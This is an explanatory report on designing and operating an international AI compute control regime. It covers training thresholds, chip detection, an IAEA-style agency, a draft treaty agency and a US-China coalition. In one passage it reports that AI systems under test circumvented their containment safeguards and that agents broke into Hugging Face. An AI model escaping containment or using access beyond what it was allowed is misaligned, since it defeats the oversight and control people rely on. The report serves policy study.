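# Who would run an international AI compute control regime, and how it would handle violations and disputes

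## What compute control is, and what the technical studies leave open

Compute control is a proposed way to limit dangerous artificial intelligence through an international agreement on the chips used to train it. Developers train large AI systems on thousands of specialised chips, which run in data centres for weeks or months. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. The states that join the agreement, called Parties or signatories, would forbid training above an agreed amount of compute, supervise training somewhat below that amount, and keep the necessary chips where they can be monitored. The rules, institutions and technical measures for doing this make up a control regime. The regime's operator runs it from day to day, which includes inspecting sites, keeping the register of chips and approving training runs.

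No such regime exists as of December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, placed the international proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", and diplomacy since then has not extended to limits on compute. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI after meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), neither their content nor a date for negotiating them is public. The two leaders also agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but did not explain how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A US-Chinese channel for AI emergencies was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of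 Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord in that title protects supply chains and does not limit AI training.

### Why chips

An AI system needs algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy algorithms and data at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case for focusing on compute largely on this difference. Developers of the most capable models need chips, and the compute they use in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters fill buildings and use a lot of power, so outsiders can notice them. Governments can withhold chips but not published ideas, and inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they calculate.

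Chips are also expensive, and few firms make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 cost more than $300 million. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

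Compute is still only a stand-in for what states care about, which is what the finished system can do. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Scher and his co-authors work there. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they choose compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a new system will be able to do.

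Compute also becomes a worse proxy for ability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a limit fixed today would in two years allow systems as capable as those that now need nine times as much compute. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms and allows the limits to be changed, which means someone must have the power to change them.

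### Units and thresholds

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Inspectors can add up the capacity of different chips in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision.

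A compute threshold is the amount above which an agreement forbids or supervises an activity. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would limit post-training, the further training of an existing model, to 10^23 FLOP, and they define it to include any training of a model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them for anyone to download. States cannot recall those models, so the lower limit on post-training is meant to prevent large improvements to them.

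These limits would have little effect without access to the machines. The draft would therefore require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be housed in a monitored facility, meaning a site that the Party has declared and that inspectors can enter. Each Party would also submit a register of the chips in these clusters and update it at least every 90 days.

The number 16 comes from a calculation of how long that many H100s would take to reach the compute thresholds. An H100 works about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. At 8-bit precision and half their theoretical capacity, sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP a second. Someone with an undeclared cluster of this size could thus reach the monitored range, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where runs are forbidden.

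Other proposals set different thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) designs a "pause button" for training above 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, both set a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The thresholds below come from a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the Existential Risk Observatory. The last column is calculated by applying the previous paragraph's assumptions to a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

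| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on speed or cluster size | Time for 10,000 H100-equivalents to reach the prohibited size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 | monitored above 16 H100-equivalents | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | 12 days |
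| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^17 | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^18 | 3.2 years |

The ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand because Scher and colleagues want to stop the advance of general AI altogether, while Aguirre wants to prohibit superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence but allow supervised systems that come close. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling below the level at which they expect danger. Aguirre's ceiling also counts compute differently, since it includes everything that goes into a model's output, including the compute for running the model.

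A higher ceiling permits more capable systems, but it also lengthens the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs to complete the forbidden activity after starting it. A violator with 10,000 chips would need about a day to cross the strictest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, and more than three years to cross the loosest. Under the strictest ceiling, an institution would therefore have about a day to stop the run. Crossing 10^24 FLOP would not by itself produce a superintelligence, so the breakout time is not the time to catastrophe.

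### Three technical problems

Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three components of an international AI agreement. Rules define what the Parties commit to. An institutional structure enforces the rules, resolves disputes and penalises violations. Technical mechanisms, such as chip tracking, inspections and export controls, check compliance and help ensure it. Their study covers only the technical mechanisms, and starts from the principle that enough capacity to violate the agreement must never exist outside the control regime.

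The paper derives three sub-problems from this principle. The first is to keep supervised chips from escaping control, meaning that nobody uses a monitored facility for a forbidden run. The second is to move new chips from the factory into monitored facilities, so that nobody acquires them uncontrolled. The third is to find existing chips that their owners never declared. The paper sorts the measures in eight published proposals by sub-problem and finds that most attention had gone to preventing escape.

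They expect that states can prevent escape with known methods. Inspectors would have continuous access to the chips at first, cameras and meters would record activity, and trusted machines would rerun a share of the declared work to see whether the results match. Several of these tools are unfinished. If doubts remain, the operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Much of their confidence rests on this last resort.

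They also think uncontrolled acquisition looks tractable, because so few factories matter. Every new chip can be tracked from fabrication to installation, and if tracking fails, production can stop.

Both conclusions depend on an action that someone must order. Cutting the power at a facility is technically simple, but it would be a grave step for an international body if the facility belonged to a major power that objected. A halt to production would affect a few companies in a few countries, whose governments would want a say in the decision. Koopmanschap and Barten state that they do not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions, and that these may become constraints before the technical limits do.

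Detecting hidden capacity is the sub-problem where they expect failure first. Their main finding is that facilities are mostly detectable down to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can see. An earlier estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, of which there are millions.

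If the owner does conceal the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to keep secret. Ownership data give a rough upper bound on how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

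The figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source analysis, as those who use it acknowledge. An image classifier recognised every facility above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues reach a similar figure by judgement. They think intelligence services can probably locate data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but say it is unclear whether they can locate those of 1,000.

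This finding is a problem for the strictest proposal in the table. A concealed cluster in the uncertain range could pass 10^24 FLOP in about a day, or in about three hours if it had 100,000 chips and used them equally well. The larger cluster would need almost four months to reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time for a leak, an inspection or a diplomatic warning. Progress in algorithms shortens this time, because Parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling to cover the same capabilities.

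### What perfect detection would not settle

At the end of their study, Koopmanschap and Barten say they have set aside "who operates the control regime, how it is governed, what triggers a response", and how signatories resolve their disputes. They call this a separate line of research. It would be needed even if every chip reported its activity accurately.

Suppose a monitored facility reports a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and nobody doubts the number. Under the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, the run is lawful with approval if it produces a new model, but forbidden if it is post-training of an old one. The host state says the model is new, but a rival points out that it incorporates large parts of a model from before the agreement.

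Better sensors would not help settle four questions. The first is who operates the regime, which determines whether the report goes to an international agency, the rival's own inspectors, or a ministry of the host state. The second is governance, meaning who may suspend the run and whether one objecting state can prevent the suspension. The third is the response trigger, the event or finding that obliges or permits a response. It might be the report itself or a formal finding of non-compliance, but a formal finding takes weeks, and 10,000 chips finish this run in 14 hours. The fourth is who decides what "new" means. Unless both states accept that decision in advance, each will follow its own reading.

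The example depends on the difference between verification and enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Enforcement is what states or institutions do about a breach. Baker and colleagues consider verification essential to timely and effective enforcement, but it does not ensure that enforcement follows. A state may also break the rules openly, and Scher and colleagues note that their methods for detecting covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, other action to disrupt the project.

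Nuclear control largely separates verification from enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects and reports, while states decide on penalties, alone or through the UN Security Council. This separation is harder to maintain with chips, because a device that checks what a chip is doing might also be able to switch it off. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such dual-purpose mechanisms and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

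Verification can also end without a clear finding, because a suspected violator may refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues observe that others could then presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Either way, someone must have the authority to conclude that a violation occurred.

### Five candidates for the operator

Proposals for who should run a compute control regime fall into five groups. A universal agency, modelled on the nuclear and chemical inspectorates, would be open to every state and send its own inspectors. A coalition led by the United States and China would leave the main decisions to those two countries, where most frontier development takes place, and other states would join on those terms. Under international ownership, a joint body would own and run large computing facilities. Licensed chips would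 stop working unless someone renewed their permission to run, so whoever held the keys for renewal would have control. Under national control, each government would police the chips on its own territory while the others monitored it, and no central agency would enforce the agreement.

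## A universal agency modelled on nuclear and chemical inspectorates

A standing agency open to every state would follow two large precedents. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of chemical arsenals. A counterpart for AI would operate the control regime on behalf of all Parties. Academics, companies, the UN Secretary-General and the Pope all called for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but nobody had yet worked out the idea in substance, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024).

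### The case for a single agency

The main advantage of an agency is that its findings are more credible than a rival's accusations. If American analysts announce that a Chinese data centre has carried out a forbidden training run, China can call the charge a pretext. Other governments cannot check the charge if the evidence comes from intelligence that the United States will not publish. The same problems would arise if China accused an American company. An agency that recruits from many countries and answers to all of them has less to gain from a false accusation, so third states have more reason to act on its findings.

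Whoever approves a training run has to see code and data that companies guard closely. A government will also find it easier to show these to international staff bound to confidentiality than to engineers from a competing country, although it may still suspect that some staff pass information to their own governments.

An agency would also give a say to the states that do not build frontier AI but would suffer if it went wrong. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained his country's support for international oversight by pointing out that the risks cross borders (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, September 2026). *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a 2026 opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, criticises the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. It argues that a channel between the two capitals may prevent miscalculation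 but provides no verification, common standards or role for other countries, and that the rules the two powers agree on could bind everyone else.

Equal rules also matter for a practical reason. Belfield worries about "compute havens", like tax havens, where developers could escape the limits that apply to their competitors. Any state outside an agreement could become a haven, and a universal agency would leave the fewest states outside.

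Finally, few governments can judge a frontier training run on their own. Belfield expects national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to gain from dividing the work. One might study how models work internally while another tests whether they help people make biological weapons. Companies would also benefit because they could submit the same information once instead of a dozen times.

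### How the two existing agencies work

The IAEA dates from 1957 and the OPCW from 1997. Both have an assembly in which every member has one vote, a smaller council that makes most decisions, and a permanent staff under a director.

The IAEA's assembly is the General Conference, which meets once a year. It approves the budget and elects 22 of the 35 members of the Board of Governors. The outgoing Board picks the other 13, mostly from the states most advanced in nuclear technology. The Board approves inspection agreements, appoints the Director General with the Conference's consent, and decides whether a state has broken its obligations.

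The OPCW's Conference of the States Parties elects all 41 members of the Executive Council. Seats are divided among regional groups, and the selection takes into account the size of each country's chemical industry. The Council needs 28 votes, two thirds of all its members, to decide matters of substance. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, carries out the inspections. No state has a veto in the OPCW or the IAEA.

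The chemical and nuclear regimes differ in how equally they treat their members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW implements, forbids chemical weapons to every Party, and its inspectors watched both the United States and Russia destroy their stockpiles. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which relies on the IAEA for inspections, allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires only the others to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. An AI agency could follow either pattern. If it let today's leading developers continue while holding everyone else below a threshold, it would cause the same kind of resentment that the NPT has caused for decades.

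### The International Superintelligence Agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains the most detailed constitution for such an agency. The draft appeared in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. It uses the same training limits as Scher and colleagues. The drafters say that they are not policymakers, that their numbers are guesses, and that in practice the provisions would probably be split among several treaties.

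The proposed International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would have the same three organs as the OPCW, but its Executive Council would resemble the UN Security Council in membership. The Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) would hold five of the 15 seats. The Conference of the Parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, spread fairly across regions. Each member would have one vote and, unlike on the Security Council, none would have a veto.

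| | IAEA | OPCW | ISIA (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 35 members: 22 elected, 13 designated | 41 members, all elected | 15 members: 10 elected, 5 permanent |
| Usual majority in the council | simple majority; two thirds for the budget | two thirds of all members on matters of substance | simple majority |
| Who chooses the head | Board, with the General Conference's approval | Conference, on the Council's recommendation | Council, by two thirds |
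| Members | about 180 | 193 | none yet |
| Staff (mid-2020s, approximate) | 2,500 | 500 | not specified |
| Yearly regular budget (mid-2020s, approximate) | over €400 million | €80 million | not specified; Parties pay on a scale derived from the UN's |

The Council needs ten members present to meet. It can approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, by majority vote. It needs a two-thirds vote to appoint or recall the Director-General, or to approve a carve-out, which exempts activities the Director-General considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving vehicles. A carve-out may even permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's supervision.

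If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds, the boundaries of forbidden research, or the size at which a cluster needs monitoring, with immediate effect. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the Council can't reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting.

If researchers published a method that trains equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the Director-General could lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day, whereas an ordinary negotiation might take years. The draft does not bar the Director-General from reissuing a change that the Council has let lapse, so the Director-General could perhaps keep it in force a month at a time, at the risk of recall.

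The treaty's articles are far harder to change. An amendment passes only if every Party accepts it, or if the Council recommends it and no Party rejects the recommendation within 90 days. Any member state could therefore block a change to the treaty's purposes but not to the numbers in it, which matter more to a company planning a training run.

### One training run, from report to approval

A company might want to train a new model with 10^23 FLOP, which is a tenth of the ceiling and ten times the level at which supervision begins. On 1,000 H100-equivalents, the computation would take about 28 hours under the assumptions used earlier for larger clusters.

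The company's government has to report the run to the ISIA before it starts, including all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. The government must also give the agency's staff supervised access to all the training data, with a log of who looked at what and protection against copying. The staff can ask for further documents. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during the run, and the government has to report each change the company makes.

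The agency then has 30 days to respond. If it does not, the run counts as approved. If it needs longer, it can extend the period by giving notice, as often as it likes, and the government's only remedy is to appeal to the Director-General or the Council. This route of appeal suggests that the Secretariat's staff make the first decision, though the draft attributes it only to "the ISIA". The article on training names just one ground for refusal, insufficient access to the data.

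Once training begins, the agency may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until the agency considers it safe to continue. After training, its officials may test the model and use the results to revise the thresholds. Other Parties can receive a summary of the tests but not the model. The agency keeps what it learned about the run confidential unless it concludes that the run violated the treaty, in which case it must give all Parties enough information to judge for themselves.

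Approving this run could take 25 times as long as the training. A pause order would have to arrive within 28 hours, or within three hours if the run used 10,000 chips. The agency would therefore control runs of this size mainly by deciding whether to let them start. The draft is weakest on that decision, because it does not set out what a reviewer should look for in the code and data.

### Belfield's agency and its hold over chips

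Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency. Like the IAEA, it would have a dual mandate to spread the benefits of AI and to make sure that nobody develops it unsafely, whereas the ISIA's purpose is to stop the advance towards superintelligence. Belfield's agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. It would supervise only the largest training runs, above roughly 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the ISIA's ceiling.

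Belfield would build the agency in five steps. National safety institutes would first test the newest models, then set up ways to share data and methods. Governments would then turn the resulting practices into common standards at international AI summits. The fourth step is monitoring, which would start with light measures such as checking whether companies have published what they promised and perhaps collecting cryptographic reports from the chips. The last step is visits to data centres, limited to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only a random sample of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring.

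States would join to get AI chips. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had failed to meet the agency's standards. This follows the NPT, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. The agreement would need only a few active participants, because the crucial suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Reports from six companies (NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a register of chips.

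Belfield thinks export denial works because stockpiled chips are of little use to a developer, who falls behind within a few years without the newest generation. This holds for a race at the frontier, but old H100s can still be used to exceed a fixed ceiling such as the ISIA's. Export denial would therefore work better for an agency that supervises the most advanced developers than for one that tries to hold everybody at a level the world has already passed.

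Belfield's agency might not be universal. He sees an advantage in having every major developer in one forum, but he expects American-Chinese antagonism, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage to make this difficult. He thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Much of the case for a universal agency would not apply to such a body, because its findings about China would come from China's rivals.

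Other designs split up the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four bodies: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint project for safety research. Only the standards organisation could act as an operator in the sense used here. Belfield also discusses a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions, much as international civil aviation bodies do, and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. Governments would find that easier to accept than foreign inspectors in their data centres, but the agency would learn about a training run from the state with the most reason to hide it.

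### What governments asked for in September 2026

The idea gained official support on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the UN General Assembly. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the benefits of AI, then discusses systems that recently circumvented the safeguards meant to contain them during testing. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

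Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes the appeal's three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. Governments should coordinate standards, report serious incidents to one another and ensure that all regions have access to expertise. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

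Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had signed at the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The countries were Finland, Norway, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The President of the European Commission signed as well. The United States, China, Britain and France did not, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. Of the countries that supply the crucial chips and machines, only the Netherlands signed.

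Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico he would personally prefer a new body of that kind within the UN, but he left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not stop the initiative. He hopes Washington and Beijing will join. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which covered the same interview.

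The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds. The institution it describes would "convene states" when a system crosses a threshold, a much weaker power than the ISIA's power to stop a run. It would also judge danger by a system's capabilities, so states would meet after the training that a compute threshold is meant to prevent. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, called for more in *Statement* (2026), welcoming world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but writing that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

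In the same month, American and Chinese experts proposed AI safeguards that news reports called "nuclear-style", though the proposal does not include an inspectorate. The experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson would allow only humans to authorize AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and would have the two countries jointly define "meaningful human control" and set up a military hotline for AI incidents. These measures borrow from the part of nuclear diplomacy that prevents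 accidental war. They would regulate how the two militaries use AI but would not limit how much compute anyone may use to train it, and neither government has endorsed them.

Critics of the IAEA analogy have long objected that an agency needs the major powers to agree about the danger, as they did about nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not about AI. Belfield replied in 2024 that the key states already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would provide evidence about the rest. Events in September 2026 only partly support him. Xi said that China and the United States both have a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but Trump, according to The Tribune, kept calling the wider alarm a "hoax".

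### How long an agency takes to build

Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades to develop. The IAEA's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Its standard inspection agreement followed in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded. Some critics say the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that, by most assessments, it has built consensus on safeguards and detected non-compliance. If he is right, its success is partly due to its slow growth, since states accepted intrusive inspections only after years of milder ones.

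The ISIA would not have years to prepare. It would need inspectors, secure offices and working procedures almost from the first day, because Parties would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit their registers, with the agency watching. For the OPCW, a preparatory commission spent the four years between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and its entry into force recruiting and training inspectors. The AI treaty provides for no such stage, though national safety institutes could supply some of the first staff.

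The default rules for chip factories and clusters limit the damage that an unready agency could cause. If the ISIA cannot monitor a chip factory, the factory must stop making AI chips. If it cannot tell what a cluster is doing, the owner must power the cluster off. Delay would then cost the industry money instead of leaving dangerous work unwatched, and governments would press the agency to certify facilities before it was ready. For training runs the default is approval, so an overworked office could approve a run by missing the 30-day deadline and forgetting to send an extension notice.

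### Outvoting the great powers

The United States and China would each have one of 15 votes on a Council that could order their leading companies to stop work. The five permanent members could not pass a decision by themselves, or block one that the other ten supported. Appointing or dismissing the Director-General would take a two-thirds majority, so the ten elected members could do either even if every permanent member objected. When only ten members attend, six votes are enough to make a lower threshold permanent.

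No state has a veto in the IAEA or the OPCW, and the great powers belong to both. But most of the IAEA's contested votes concern the nuclear programmes of weaker states, which probably makes the lack of a veto easier for the great powers to accept. The OPCW is a better precedent for an agency that would inspect powerful states, because it sent inspectors to American and Russian chemical weapons depots. However, both governments had already decided to give up those weapons, and neither Washington nor Beijing has decided to give up frontier AI.

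A veto would make it easier for the permanent members to join, but each could then use it to shield its own laboratories. A narrower concession would require their consent for changes to the thresholds but not for inspections or pause orders. They would know what they had agreed to, and the agency could still enforce it. However, the Director-General could no longer adjust the thresholds quickly as algorithms improve.

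A Party that lost an important vote could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment under the agency's supervision. No agency could force a nuclear power to comply, and the draft relies in the end on other states' willingness to act against a project outside the treaty.

The Security Council guarantees seats to the victors of the Second World War but not to the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan, without which nobody can make advanced chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a member of the UN, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it might not be able to join an AI agency. The IAEA handles a similar problem by inspecting nuclear facilities in Taiwan without counting it as a member. The IAEA's rule for designating Board members would also suit an AI agency better than the Security Council's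 list, if the seats went to the states most advanced in chips and AI.

### Defining a dangerous training run

Nuclear inspectors look for materials such as plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms of it as roughly enough to make a bomb. That figure depends on physics, so it does not change from year to year. A given number of FLOP, however, can train a more capable model as algorithms improve.

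The ISIA treaty is designed to make its limits as mechanical to apply as possible. Inspectors count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the total in the format actually used, whichever is higher, so that a developer gains nothing by switching to less precise arithmetic. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same task. Any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the agency does not have to prove what the developer intended.

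Chemical weapons posed a similar difficulty, because many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted use, in a type and quantity that fit that use. For routine inspections, the treaty also lists specific chemicals that governments must declare. Inspectors can work mostly from these lists, while the general ban covers substances nobody has thought of yet. The AI draft similarly combines numerical limits with a broader ban on superintelligence. But chemists can usually establish how toxic a compound is, whereas nobody can yet confidently predict what a training run will produce.

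Some critics object more fundamentally that AI is intangible software, so inspectors have nothing to inspect. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for its training, which depends on physical chips. He projected that by 2030 the largest training runs could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents. His reply is convincing for runs on that scale but much weaker at the bottom of the ISIA's supervised range, where sixteen H100s are enough.

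## A coalition led by the United States and China

An order to stop a frontier training run would almost always go to an American or a Chinese company. In a coalition led by the two countries, their own governments would issue such orders, and other states would join on terms those governments had set. Scher and colleagues worked out this arrangement in November 2025, two months after their institute's draft for a universal agency. They kept that draft's compute thresholds but replaced most of its institutions.

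### The case for letting two powers decide

The United States and China do most of the world's frontier AI development, so no limit would hold without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next developer would reach their level in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to have enough influence to bring other states into the agreement, or to suppress AI development in those that refuse.

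A council of two also has fewer possible objections to overcome than a larger one. If decisions require consensus and each member has an independent 10% chance of objecting, 81% of proposals pass with two members, 59% with five and 21% with fifteen. Governments do not object independently of one another, and these two disagree more than most, but each additional veto makes agreement less likely. The two-member council does not have this advantage over the September draft's council of fifteen, which would mostly decide by majority. That council could also act quickly if the United States and China agreed to join, but they would much more readily accept a body that could not outvote them.

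The two powers would also rely on evidence they already trust. Their intelligence agencies probably know where the largest data centres are. Scher and colleagues think building a comparable intelligence service inside an international body would be unprecedented and unnecessary. Neither the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles nor START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, had one. Each side checked the other, and START I led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. A president does not have to question the loyalty of his own inspectors. Third states might doubt those inspectors' reports, but that matters less if the two powers can respond to a violation without help.

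The best precedent for a coalition that starts with two countries is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967, and 191 parties have since joined. However, France and China stayed out until 1992 and enlarged their nuclear arsenals before joining. An AI coalition could not wait that long for a developer two years behind the leaders to join.

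### A council of two and a technical body

The coalition would have an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the CTB's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once. The CTB would coordinate the daily work through divisions for chip tracking, chip use, research controls, intelligence and other tasks. Only Council members would fund the regular budget.

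All "proactive" decisions of the Council require consensus, so either member can block a proposal. Each member can also veto decisions of the CTB. The Director-General keeps the power from the September draft to change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change ends after 30 days unless both members approve it. It is unclear whether either member could veto the change sooner, because Scher and colleagues write only that the CTB's quick decisions are subject to a possible veto.

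A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, who must be on site. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist kept by the CTB, which gives reviewers a standard that the September draft lacked. According to the commentary on this article, however, such runs need a report but no approval. That description may be left over from an earlier version.

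### What changed between September and November

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all Parties | yes | none |
| Executive Council | 15 members | the United States and China at first |
| Usual decision rule | simple majority, no veto | consensus, with a veto over the CTB for each member |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | the agency has 30 days, and its silence counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing |
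| Auditors in high-risk organisations | sent by the agency | sent by the United States and China |
| Information on declared training runs | confidential unless the agency concludes that a run broke the treaty | shared with the United States and China |
| Regular budget | all Parties pay | Council members pay |

Other states lose most from the removal of the assembly. If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, the September provision on the agency's organs, would have let all Parties determine policy, oversee the budget, elect the Council and consider the compliance cases the Council reported. Under the November provisions, Parties outside the Council have no vote on any of these. Every Party still sends a representative to the CTB's research division, which defines forbidden research, subject to the Council's veto.

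The auditors would work inside organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from forbidden research. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It assigned these audits to the agency's own staff. Under the November text, American and Chinese auditors might instead work inside a former AI laboratory in Canada.

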